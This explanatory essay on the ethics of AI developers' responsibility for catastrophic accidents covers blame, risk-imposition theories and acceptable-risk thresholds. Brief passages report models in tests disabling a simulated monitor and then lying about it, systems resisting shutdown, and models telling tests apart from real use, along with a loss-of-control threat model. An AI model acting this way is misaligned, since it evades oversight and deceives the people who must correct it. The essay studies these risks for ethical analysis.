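# Moral responsibility for the risks of building powerful AI: blame for accidental catastrophe and the duty of caution

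## What does it mean to hold an AI developer responsible for an accident?

Moral responsibility for AI risk, a topic in applied ethics, concerns what the people who build powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems owe to everyone those systems might harm, and whether the builders deserve blame if great harm follows that none of them wanted. A developer is a company or other body that trains such systems, including the people who make its decisions and do its work. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, up to human extinction.

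Most of the ideas about responsibility for accidents are older than AI. Courts and philosophers have long argued about captains who lose ships and doctors who harm patients. AI developers are in a stranger position because they understand so little about their own systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that developers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does or predict exactly how it will fail.

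### How an AI accident could become a catastrophe

An AI system could cause a catastrophe against its makers' wishes in at least three ways. It could pursue goals they never intended, it could break down in a job where lives depend on it, or someone could turn it into a weapon because the makers failed to prevent that.

Developers train AI models on examples and feedback rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so a model may learn goals its developers did not intend. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent (a system that takes actions of its own) to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals conflict with the intentions of its developers or users.

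The feared accident involves a highly capable AI system that has a wrong goal, hides its actions and resists shutdown until people can no longer regain control of it. The system would need the ability to do this, a tendency to use that ability against its overseers, and an opportunity, such as access to energy grids or financial networks. Researchers have observed small parts of this behavior in laboratory tests. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated monitoring mechanism and then made false statements about having done so.

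Experts dispute whether such behaviour could grow into a catastrophe. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems then available could not cause a loss of control. But they relied on evidence published before December 2025, and they report that the length of task agents can complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so their judgement goes out of date quickly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), which 40 experts produced for the United Nations in July, is more recent. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the panel found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and noted that some systems had resisted human attempts to shut them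 down.

An AI system can fail in a critical use without having a wrong goal. AI errors have already contributed to medical misdiagnoses and financial losses, and in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions they were asked. Bengio and colleagues found no combination of methods that makes AI reliable enough for critical uses. The harms established so far are small. To kill a million people, an error would have to spread, for instance through many agents that share one underlying model and fail together, and there is little evidence of such linked failures in deployed systems.

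When someone misuses a model, that person intends the harm, and the developer's part is failing to prevent it. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It is still uncertain how much the difficulty of obtaining materials holds attackers back, and whether AI mainly helps beginners or skilled people. Whatever the answers, the companies' decision to add safeguards matters for blame because it shows that they had considered the danger and could not rule it out.

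### Four meanings of "responsible"

After a disaster, many people will call the developer responsible, but they may mean different things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this confusion with a story about a drunken sea captain, which a chapter of *Hart on Responsibility* examines. As captain, he is responsible for the ship. He gets drunk, loses the ship, and insists that the storm was responsible, meaning that it caused the loss.

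The captain claims only that the storm *caused* the loss. Someone can cause harm without deserving blame for it. Placani and Broadhead, in *Risk and Responsibility in Context*, give the case of Julia, who breaks a window because James pushes her against it. Julia caused the breakage, as a falling branch might have, but nobody should think worse of her for it.

By contrast, the captain's role gives him a *duty to prevent* the loss. Such a duty exists before anything goes wrong. Placani and Broadhead give the example of a supermarket's night manager, who must make sure the shelves are full by morning and remains answerable for them even if a careless clerk drops the stock.

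Someone may also *owe an answer or compensation* after the harm has happened, even if another party is more at fault. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (Lima and Cha, 2020) recounts the first case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, in which the safety operator was mainly to blame but Uber bore the liability. Volvo promised in advance to accept liability for accidents involving its self-driving cars. Some laws impose strict liability, a duty to pay for harm one has caused even if one took every reasonable care.

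Last, a person may *deserve blame*, which is the gravest of the four claims and the hardest to establish. Hart listed a further sense of responsibility, the capacity to understand what law or morality requires and to act on it, and he treated moral blame as a counterpart of legal liability. Capacity is better seen as a precondition of blame. It is also why there is little basis at present for calling the AI system itself responsible. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, treats AI systems as objects, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares them with dogs, which can injure people but cannot bear responsibility for it.

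### Wrong acts and blameworthy people

Wrongness belongs to acts and blameworthiness to people, and one can occur without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) has a useful case. John presses a button on the wall of a gym. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John had no good reason to start the machine, he did something wrong. But suppose he took the button for a light switch. Then he has an excuse, meaning a consideration that blocks blame for an act that was nonetheless wrong. (The excuse may fail if his ignorance was his own fault.)

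If John had instead known what the button did and pressed it to knock Mary out of the path of a bullet, he would have had a justification, and the act would not have been wrong. *Philosophy 34*, Pomona College's course notes on Hart, draws the same distinction between people who act in ignorance, whom we excuse, and people who kill in self-defence, whom we think justified.

After a catastrophe, developers could offer a justification or an excuse. They could justify their actions by arguing that the benefits were worth the risk, and if that argument is sound, other developers may take the same risk. The excuse would be that they could not have known. It admits that the catastrophe should not have happened, and no developer can use it again because everyone will then know about the risk.

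What, then, does blame require? Philosophers usually name five conditions, though they disagree about the content of each and about whether all five are necessary:

- *Agency*: the person can understand moral reasons and act on them.
- *Causal contribution*: what the person did, or failed to do, helped to bring the harm about.
- *Control*: the person acted freely, without coercion or manipulation.
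- *Knowledge*: the person was aware of what they were doing and of what might follow, or at least should have been.
- *Wrongdoing*: the person did something they ought not to have done.

Some philosophers deny that blame requires wrongdoing. They hold that a person who does what they believe to be wrong deserves blame even if the act was in fact permissible.

Lima and Cha think that the people who build AI easily meet the agency and control conditions for responsibility, but that causation and knowledge are harder to establish. A system that learns and acts for itself may break the causal chain between the developer's conduct and the harm, and so may a malicious user. Lawyers call this an intervening act, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would allow developers that defence only if a sophisticated attack got past their safeguards. That seems right, at least for misuse, because if the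 developer had a duty to prevent an act, the fact that it happened can hardly cancel the duty.

Knowledge is the harder condition because other conditions depend on it. In discussing contamination from genetically modified crops, *Gone with the Wind* argues that limited knowledge makes causation and wrongdoing unclear, as well as foresight, since a farmer who does not know what a crop can do can hardly judge whether planting it breaks a norm. Philosophers also disagree about how exact the foresight must be. Some hold that a person must have believed this kind of event could result, while others require only a belief that someone might come to harm. If a developer's staff thought their model might somehow do grave damage but never thought of electricity grids, and the model then wrecked a grid, they had the foresight needed for blame only on the second view.

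How much developers can foresee is partly a technical question. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* stresses that AI agents cause harm in ways that are hard to predict, which makes negligence hard to prove. But *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) treats a model's invention of false information as a calculable result of its design and input, and therefore a foreseeable engineering risk. That argument concerns fabrications like those that have embarrassed lawyers in court, and it does not extend to a system that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards.

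### Three developers, one disaster

Imagine three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, in three otherwise identical worlds. Each releases a similar AI system to run electricity grids. Each system has the same hidden defect, cuts the power across a continent in midwinter, and causes a million deaths. None of the developers wanted this.

Alder's managers had a test result that revealed the danger, and they released the system anyway. Birch's managers had no such result because their engineers skipped a test that competent developers ordinarily run and that would have exposed the defect. Cedar's engineers ran every known test, and none could have found the defect.

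American criminal codes commonly mark these differences with four grades of fault, and an accident that is nobody's fault falls below all four.

| Grade | State of mind | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Aims at the harm | A developer that wanted the blackout |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain the harm will follow | A developer sure of the blackout that released for profit |
| Recklessness | Knowingly takes an unjustified risk with others | Alder |
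| Negligence | Misses, or fails to guard against, a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed or guarded against | Birch |
| Blameless accident | Took reasonable care and could not have discovered the danger | Cedar |

Alder's case falls under recklessness, not knowledge, because its managers knew that a disaster was possible but were not certain it would happen. But knowingly taking a risk is not always reckless. Surgeons do it with patients every day, and we call them reckless only when the risk was unjustified. Alder's managers will therefore argue that their risk was justified, and their lawyers will point to AI's potential benefits in medicine or science. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns against letting developers claim that they can forecast the benefits accurately while calling the harms impossible to predict.

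The question for Birch is whether it took reasonable care, which Placani and Broadhead tie to the likelihood of harm, its gravity and the burden of guarding against it. Lawyers sometimes express this as an inequality in which conduct is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the burden of the precaution. If the chance of the blackout was one in 10,000, a million deaths amounts to an expected loss of 100 lives, which outweighs the burden of a routine test. But the result depends heavily on what B includes. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* mentions a version in which B is the expected benefit of the whole activity. If B included all the hoped-for benefits of AI, almost no risk would count as negligent, even one that a week of testing would have removed. The narrower reading of B suits Birch's case better because its managers did not have to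 choose between running the test and developing the technology.

Some scholars doubt that people like Birch's managers are at fault at all, because the managers never thought of the danger. Greenberg's *What Does It Say About Me?* gives Hart's answer, which is that negligent people could have taken the care the law required and did not. The doubters mostly object to criminal punishment for negligence, and only sometimes to the duty to pay damages.

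Cedar looks like the clear case of innocence. Van de Poel and Sand, two philosophers of technology, point out that some risks of new technology are impossible to know before they occur, and that it seems unfair to hold people responsible for what they cannot control. But Cedar's engineers knew that their tests may have missed a defect, even though they could not know which one. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities can escape detection before release. People dispute whether this general awareness is enough for blame, or whether ignorance of the specific defect excuses the developer. Real developers may well be more like Cedar in this respect than like the innocent John at his light switch.

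Blame is the only one of the four meanings of "responsible" that distinguishes the three developers. All three caused the deaths, had a duty to guard against such things, and would owe compensation under strict liability.

Whether anyone may justly blame a developer after a disaster is a separate question from whether anyone may demand caution of it beforehand. *The Food Warden*, a study of safety duties in synthetic biology, explains that people deserve blame only if they did something wrong, which can mean failing a responsibility they already had. So to blame Birch's managers, we must first say what testing they owed. But a government could demand caution without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. It could require Cedar to release its system one small region at a time, or to keep human operators ready to take back control of the grid. Whether that demand would be fair depends on the size of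 the risk and how burdensome the precaution is, not on whether Cedar's engineers would deserve blame if the grid failed.

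## Is it wrong to expose people to a risk if no harm follows?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in a bridge that is opening for a ship. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of a crash that kills the driver, the passenger and the passenger's two closest relatives. Häggström expects any sane passenger to refuse. He compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. Altman also hoped to give his customers something useful, but in Häggström's view, releasing the model would risk a harm far greater than the benefit.

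Häggström admits the cases differ. The passengers know their risk is 1%, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The stakes are also far higher, since a model might do enormous good or kill eight billion people. And the driver asks his passengers first. Häggström thinks all three differences make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's, but only the third clearly does. An unknown risk might be much smaller than 1%, and a large benefit can justify a risk that five minutes cannot.

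He concludes that it is "morally impermissible" for the leading companies to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it will not kill everyone. This conclusion depends on a factual claim, that the risk is large, and a moral claim, that imposing such a risk is wrong even if no harm follows. Philosophers have several competing theories of when it is wrong to impose a risk, and not all of these theories support his conclusion.

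### Why a lucky escape does not settle the matter

Suppose the driver jumps and everyone survives. He did nothing wrong if only actual results matter, but Sven Ove Hansson (2004) rejects that view in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. He gives the case of an engineer who lets a heavy load cross a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. The bridge holds, but hardly anyone would say she acted rightly. Results also can't guide her decision, because she has to make it before she knows them. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) make the same point in *Ethical risk for AI* about reckless driving, which may be wrong even when the driver hits nobody.

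When nobody is hurt, it is harder to say why exposing people to a risk is wrong. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein holds that being put at risk is itself a harm. Stephen Perry disagrees, and *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) explains why with the example of workers who breathe a toxin that makes a quarter of them ill. Each worker either has the characteristics that let the toxin do its damage or lacks them. The 25% figure reflects our ignorance of which workers have these characteristics, and workers without them lose nothing by being exposed.

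Perry still thinks the lucky workers have a complaint, because they have an interest in nobody endangering their health, and a right can protect that interest too. Bowen, in *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, regards such cases as a serious problem for the view that rights exist to protect well-being, since the lucky workers' well-being is intact. John Oberdiek avoids the problem by tying the wrong to autonomy. He agrees with Perry that risks are not harms, but argues that a person exposed to a risk has fewer safe options.

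### Weighing expected harm against expected benefit

Consequentialists judge acts by how good or bad their results are. When they cannot know the results, they usually use expected value, which weights both benefits and losses by their probability. If each of the four people in the taxi has 40 years left to live, the group loses an expected 1.6 years of life from the jump and saves a total of 20 minutes, so the jump is clearly wrong. Driving across town at a normal speed may well pass the same test.

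Hansson explains why this method suits road safety. If 400 people a year will die in a region without a seat-belt law and 300 with one, the law will save about 100 lives a year, because chance evens out over so many accidents. Chance does not even out in a single decision. Suppose officials must choose between a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 50 people and a one-in-ten chance of an accident that kills one. The first option has the lower expected death toll (0.05 against 0.1), but officials who choose it cannot know that fewer people will die. A nuclear war would do too much harm for any number of other good decisions to even out.

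Expected value also does not show how far apart the possible outcomes are. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) describe two bets on a coin toss. In one you win 10 or lose 1, and in the other you win 1,000,010 or lose 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, yet almost anyone would treat them very differently.

Hansson's deeper complaint is that the method ignores who bears the risk. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who will then have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Venting would cause ten expected deaths, so a consequentialist would send in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse, because sending the repairman in would be unfair to him.

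### A right not to be put at risk

Rights theorists try to account for this unfairness. If I have a right that you do not kill me, perhaps I also have a right that you do not risk killing me. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) asked how small a chance of harm is enough to violate my rights. If any chance is enough, you may not drive through the town where I live or light a gas stove next door. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

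Nozick could see no principled place to set a threshold below which risks do not count, though such a threshold is the obvious remedy. In the tradition he was defending, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Because that view sets no minimum size for a harm, people who hold it will struggle to justify a minimum probability.

David McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, avoids a threshold by denying that rights are absolute. Suppose you are away on holiday and I suddenly need a little of your medicine to stay alive. I may take it, although it is yours and I will owe you compensation. I am justified because the good I do sufficiently outweighs the burden on you, and a heavier burden would require more good. McCarthy accepts that every risk infringes a right, even the risk from a car passing your house. But a small benefit is enough to justify a tiny risk, while in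 normal circumstances no benefit would justify exposing you to high levels of radiation.

The agent's intentions may also matter. A man who goes for a Sunday drive might impose a one-in-a-million risk of death on someone who lives by the road, and he does nothing wrong. If he got the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on that person with a million-chambered gun, many people would object. McCarthy suggests they are responding to the difference between intending a bad outcome and merely foreseeing it. AI developers are like the driver in this respect, since they do not want the catastrophe.

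The number of people at risk also matters. In another of McCarthy's cases, Smith can dump a chemical in a pond, which gives one neighbour a one-in-100,000 risk of death, or in a river, which gives a million people a one-in-a-million risk each. McCarthy argues that if using the pond is impermissible, using the river must be too, because the rights of the million combine into a stronger objection. He concedes that nobody has a full account of how rights combine.

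McCarthy avoids paralysis, but his weighing of burdens and benefits comes close to the consequentialist's. Steigleder draws firmer lines. He holds that drivers may impose a risk of death on pedestrians as long as they take the precautions that keep it under control, but that a risk that could kill a great many people at once needs a special justification, even if it appears controllable. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) separates how probable a harm is from how normal it would be, and so looks for the answer in the nature of risk rather than of rights.

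### Risks that people exchange

Hansson also begins with a right not to be put at risk, and asks when we may override it. If we could do so whenever the total benefits were greater than the risks, a factory could endanger its neighbours for the sake of customers far away. If each activity on its own had to benefit everyone it endangered, all traffic would have to stop, because a stranger's driving doesn't benefit me.

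Hansson's solution is to look at the whole system of risks. I accept the risk from your car because you accept the risk from mine. I may even accept fumes from a factory whose product I never use, if people elsewhere put up with fumes from a factory whose product I do use. But such a system could still be unjust if, for example, a society gave all the dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside it. He therefore requires the system to be equitable as well as to benefit each person at risk.

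Critics doubt that the exchange is as fair as it sounds. Nozick considered a similar proposal by Charles Fried that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death. He noted that children who die from other people's risks never get a comparable benefit in return. Steigleder objects that pedestrians and cyclists might not drive at all, and that it is hard to tell whether everyone's different risks balance.

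### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that permit it. They compare people's objections one at a time and do not add them together, so a million headaches could never outweigh one death.

Contractualists disagree about which objections to compare when an act is risky. In the ex ante form of the theory, which Johann Frick developed in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), each person's objection depends on their prospects before anyone knows what will happen. In the ex post form, it depends on how people actually fare. Imagine a vaccine that spares each of a million people a month of severe pain but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each of them. Beforehand, everyone has good reason to want it. But the vaccine will probably kill somebody, and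 that person's objection is far stronger than anyone's interest in avoiding a month of pain.

The ex post form may bring back the problem of paralysis, since almost any large public project will kill someone. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends it as a viable option but admits that it seems to prohibit a range of valuable activities. The ex ante form has problems too. Rüger (2018) argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that it has implications most contractualists would find very hard to accept. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, the ex ante form cannot explain why we owe anything to the victims of risks we were permitted to take. That is a real weakness, because most people think we owe the vaccine's victims something even though the odds were good.

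*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a compromise in which we discount a person's objection only by the objective risk, not by our ignorance. If someone has an undetected allergy that makes the vaccine certain to kill her, her objection would count in full, even though nobody could have known that she was the one who would die.

### The same 8,000 deaths, scattered or all at once

Suppose a new technology gives each of the world's eight billion people a one-in-a-million risk of death. Each person's risk might be independent of everyone else's, or the risk might be shared, so that either everyone dies or no one does.

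| | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | One in a million | One in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Most likely result | Between about 7,700 and 8,300 deaths | No deaths |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 999,999 in a million |
| Worst case to plan for | A few hundred deaths more than expected | Human extinction |

Häggström does the second calculation for GPT-5 and calls 8,000 expected deaths "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he does not base his argument on it, because decision theorists dispute whether we should multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

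A consequentialist who counts only the deaths of people now alive must treat the two cases alike, and would accept either if the benefits were worth more than 8,000 lives. If she also counts future generations, the shared risk is worse, because extinction, unlike scattered deaths, would prevent every later life. On one of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimates, ten million billion people could still live on Earth, which raises the expected loss from the shared risk from 8,000 lives to ten billion. Häggström has sympathy for this argument but considers it an impractical detour when AI might kill people who are alive today. A consequentialist who is averse to risk has a further reason to fear the shared risk more, since its worst outcome is so much worse.

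On McCarthy's theory, each person suffers the same small infringement in both cases, and eight billion such infringements combine into a strong objection. Steigleder would demand a justification for both, but he thinks that for catastrophic risks we may have to tolerate too much prevention rather than too little.

The ex ante contractualist must treat the cases alike, because each person's prospects are the same. If the technology is worth more to each of us than avoiding a one-in-a-million risk, nobody can reasonably reject it. Contractualists do not add objections together, so she must give the same answer whether the risk falls on one person or on the whole of humanity.

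The ex post contractualist gets a stranger result. When the risks are independent, she knows that thousands of people will die and that each will have the strongest possible objection. Saving other people's lives might outweigh that objection, but convenience could not. When the risk is shared, there will almost certainly be no victims and so no such objection. If she discounts the objection by the one-in-a-million chance that anyone will have it, she must worry much more about 8,000 scattered deaths than about the possible end of humanity. If she does not discount it, she must forbid anything that might conceivably kill someone, which again leads to paralysis.

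Compensation can help a good deal when the risks are independent. Paying $10 million to each victim's family would cost $80 billion, or about $10 from each living person. McCarthy argues that guaranteeing compensation after the event, like paying in advance, leaves people no worse off for bearing a risk, and that it is far easier to run because nobody has to calculate the probabilities. But Nozick regarded death as the hardest case, since the dead cannot enjoy the money.

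After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so a guarantee of it is worthless and any payment would have to come in advance. Nozick thought arranging such payments would be enormously costly even for everyday risks. For a risk of extinction, each of us would also have to name a price for our own death and the deaths of our children and friends.

For a similar reason, fair exchange does not justify imposing a risk of extinction. The risks of driving are tolerable because each driver gets the same freedom in return, and because people who escape injury can care for those who are hurt and make the roads safer. Most people cannot impose an extinction risk on AI developers in return, and if they could, doing so would add to the danger everyone already faces. After an extinction, there would be no society left to compensate anyone.

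One part of Hansson's rule still applies to a shared risk: the risk must be to the advantage of each person who bears it. AI developers can argue that the risk they create meets this requirement.

### Do these theories condemn AI developers?

The answer depends largely on the size of the risk. Häggström puts the current risk of extinction from AI well into double-digit percentages. At 10%, the expected toll would be 800 million deaths among people alive today, and each of us would face a one-in-ten chance of being killed. Under nearly every theory described here, the developers would then be acting wrongly, unless the alternative to building AI were about as dangerous. Even Häggström would not object to a risk of one in a million trillion trillion. The limit must lie somewhere between these figures, and people disagree widely about where.

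Since nobody can measure the risk, it matters who bears the burden of proof. Häggström thinks that developers must show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that their present tests cannot do so. Even if models behaved the same in tests as in use, no finite set of tests could cover every situation they will meet. Scientists are right to wait for strong evidence before they accept a hypothesis, but Hansson thinks it would be hard to defend a decision-maker who ignored every sign of danger short of scientific proof. His argument gives some support to shifting the burden of proof to developers, but not to Häggström's particular estimate.

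A defender of the developers can reply that the people at risk also stand to gain. The neighbours of a polluting factory may never use its product, whereas almost anyone might benefit from a medicine that AI helped to discover. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson goes further, arguing that many other dangers threaten to destroy us and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth some risk of extinction.

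Steigleder's theory could support this defence. He would permit a practice that endangers everyone if it helps to prevent greater dangers and there is no safer way to prevent them. An AI developer who met these conditions would resemble a surgeon who offers a risky operation to a patient who will otherwise die.

An ex ante contractualist might even have to urge the developers to proceed. A woman with a year to live might have a one-in-ten chance of a cure if the companies press ahead, and none if they wait. She loses more from delay than a healthy child loses from a 1% risk of extinction. If hers is the strongest individual claim, the companies should press ahead. I think this is a problem for the theory rather than a justification for the developers, because it lets one patient's claim decide whether to risk everyone's life. Stephen John (2014) reasonably concludes in *Risk, Contractualism,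 and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that ex ante contractualism identifies important considerations but may not be able to supply a whole ethics of risk.

The comparison with surgery is also open to doubt. Steigleder contrasts the surgeon with an employer who offers a desperate worker a job among dangerous chemicals. It may be rational for the worker to accept, but that does not entitle the employer to expose him to the chemicals if she could make the workplace safer. Developers are in the employer's position if they could get most of AI's benefits later at a lower risk. Aaronson's argument would therefore have to show that building AI now is better than building it more slowly with better safeguards, not just that it is better than having no AI.

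Even if everyone stands to gain, Hansson's rule requires that the gains be shared fairly. Douglas and colleagues distinguish the people who decide about a risk from those who benefit from it and those who are exposed to it. An AI company's leaders belong to all three groups. Most of humanity is exposed without any say, which raises the question of consent. Most people may also receive only a small part of the benefit. A developer who appeals to shared gains therefore has to explain how people outside the company, including those too poor to buy its products, would receive them.

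## How large a risk of catastrophe would be too large?

Proposed limits on the risk of human extinction range from nearly one in two to far less than one in a million billion. Much of the spread comes from different assumptions about how much worse it is to kill everyone than to kill a few people, and about how much good AI would do the survivors.

### The Faust parameter

In 2023 Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of AI-caused extinction that a person would accept in return for AI's benefits. In the legend, Faust trades his soul to the devil for knowledge. Aaronson wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that his own parameter "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

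He hoped to get the answers to humanity's greatest questions in exchange. Häggström also attributes a more practical argument to him, that AI could save us from other dangers. Suppose those dangers give humanity a 10% chance of extinction this century, and AI would halve it. Adding a 2% risk from AI would bring the total to about 7%, so anyone who cared only about survival should accept the risk. A calculation like this can't show that knowledge is worth a 2% risk. A physicist who longs to know why the universe exists might think it is, while a parent with no interest in physics might accept no risk at all.

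A Faust parameter describes the risk a person would accept, so someone could set it at 2% while believing that the true risk was zero or 50%. Some readers nevertheless took Aaronson's 2% for a forecast. When a critic pressed him for a forecast, he happened to give about the same figure, a 2% chance that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and so favoured continuing "with extreme caution".

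### Why a limit on each release is not enough

Aaronson's 2% covers AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against using it to judge one model at a time. If Sam Altman could accept a 2% risk for GPT-5, he could accept it again for GPT-6, and his rivals could accept it for each of their own models. The chance of surviving *n* such releases is 0.98^*n*.

| Releases | Chance of surviving them all at 2% each | At 0.1% each |
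|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 82% | 99% |
| 35 | 49% | 97% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% |

If each release carried an independent 2% risk of human extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. To keep the total risk across all 35 to 2%, developers would have to hold the risk of each one below about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

The sum is right only if each release is a separate gamble. The 2% might instead express doubt about a single fact, such as whether a training method that every company uses can go fatally wrong. Then 35 releases might carry little more risk than one, and each safe release would be some evidence that the method was sound. This is only modestly reassuring, because later models are usually more powerful than the ones that turned out to be safe.

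Many AI companies do not use a limit on total risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they increasingly judge a model by its "marginal risk", the difference it makes compared with some baseline. If the baseline is the models already on the market, ten companies could each add half a percentage point of risk. Each could truthfully say that it had added little, although together they had added about five points. With a limit on total risk, someone has to divide the allowed amount among the companies.

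### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

At a 2% risk, the expected toll is 160 million of the people now alive, so the stakes are obviously high. Much smaller probabilities are harder to judge. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the better bet. Critics of this kind of reasoning point out that it would let anyone justify almost anything by describing a large enough prize or disaster.

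Häggström argues that whenever he crosses a street, the chance that he will start a chain of events ending in global catastrophe is surely above one in a million trillion trillion. (A driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war.) Some estimates of how many people could live if humanity settled other galaxies are so large that even this chance amounts to trillions of expected deaths. Anyone who took the calculation literally could never cross a street.

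For small risks, expected deaths are a poor rule to follow blindly, but leaving them out is dangerous. If we ignored every probability below some cutoff, a developer could divide a large risk into small pieces. With a cutoff of one in a million, someone could run 10,000 separate risks just under it and expose us to a total risk of nearly 1%.

### Kent's bound

The strictest limit comes from the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), which he wrote during a dispute over whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Kent asked what risk of extinction would be consistent with the rules that Britain already applied to radioactive waste. His reasoning goes like this:

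1. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted the yearly risk of serious harm to the people most exposed to a waste site to fall below one in a million.
2. The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people. Taking five as a typical number, the Board would not settle for a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people.
3. The world then had about six billion people, 1.2 billion times as many. If killing more people is worse at least in proportion to their number, the risk of killing everyone must be at least 1.2 billion times smaller.
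4. One in a million divided by 1.2 billion is roughly 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion, per year.

Kent concluded that an acceptable risk must be far below even this figure, because sensible people fear one enormous loss more than many small losses with the same total. He based his calculation on the level at which operators could stop reducing the risk. Using the Board's absolute ceiling of one in 100,000 instead would make the result ten times larger, which hardly matters on this scale.

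A more serious doubt concerns the Board's aim. If it was to limit the number of deaths, Kent's step from five people to six billion is fair. But if it was to keep each exposed person's risk at or below one in a million, a one-in-a-million yearly risk of extinction would meet it for everyone on Earth. An ex ante contractualist, who considers each person's prospects separately, would read the rule this way. The two readings give limits that differ by a factor of a billion.

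Kent's calculation also leaves out benefits. He considers this objection partly fair, but replies that nobody would have allowed the collider experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, whatever physicists might have learned. This reply is weaker for AI. People accept many road deaths every year because driving is so useful, and a technology that cured common diseases could be worth more than driving.

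If future generations count, the limit becomes even stricter. Kent supposes that ten billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, with lives of 100 years each. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times as many as a catastrophe would end directly, and lowers the limit to 10⁻²² per year. He notes that the rules on radioactive waste already promised future people at least as much protection as present ones. But those rules protect people who will exist, and Kent admits that it is harder to say who suffers if future people never exist. He suggests asking whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die. Anyone who answers yes places a high value on the people who could come after us.

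Some physicists and officials preferred an "asteroid test", which would allow an artificial risk of extinction if it was smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Kent objected that although everyone dies eventually, we would have little sympathy for an industry that killed 10,000 people a year and called the number small compared with natural deaths. Aaronson's appeal to other dangers is stronger because he hopes that AI will reduce them, whereas the asteroid test would allow a new risk even if taking that risk did nothing to protect us from asteroids.

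### What regulators ask of aircraft and reactors

Regulators in other industries have used numerical limits for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, an airliner flying 3,000 hours a year would have such a failure about once in 330,000 years. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

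These limits use different units from a Faust parameter. Spread evenly over a century, a 2% risk is about one in 5,000 per year, which is twice the level that the British nuclear regulator calls unacceptable. The table shows the expected deaths per year if we used each figure as the limit on the risk of killing all eight billion people now alive.

| Limit | Yearly risk | Expected deaths per year |
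|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's 2%, spread over a century | 1 in 5,000 | 1.6 million |
| British nuclear, "unacceptable" above | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| British nuclear, "broadly acceptable" below | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| Kent's bound | Far below 1 in a million billion | Far below 1 in 125,000 years |

The nuclear limits were not meant for extinction risks, and an expected 8,000 deaths a year would be hard to call "broadly acceptable". The people who set limits for reactors and aircraft could also assume that others would survive an accident and learn from it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that even for some everyday uses of AI, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first, society has not agreed on an acceptable failure rate and has no record of accidents from which to derive one. It calls for public deliberation to set these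 rates, since engineers and companies have no authority to choose them for everyone.

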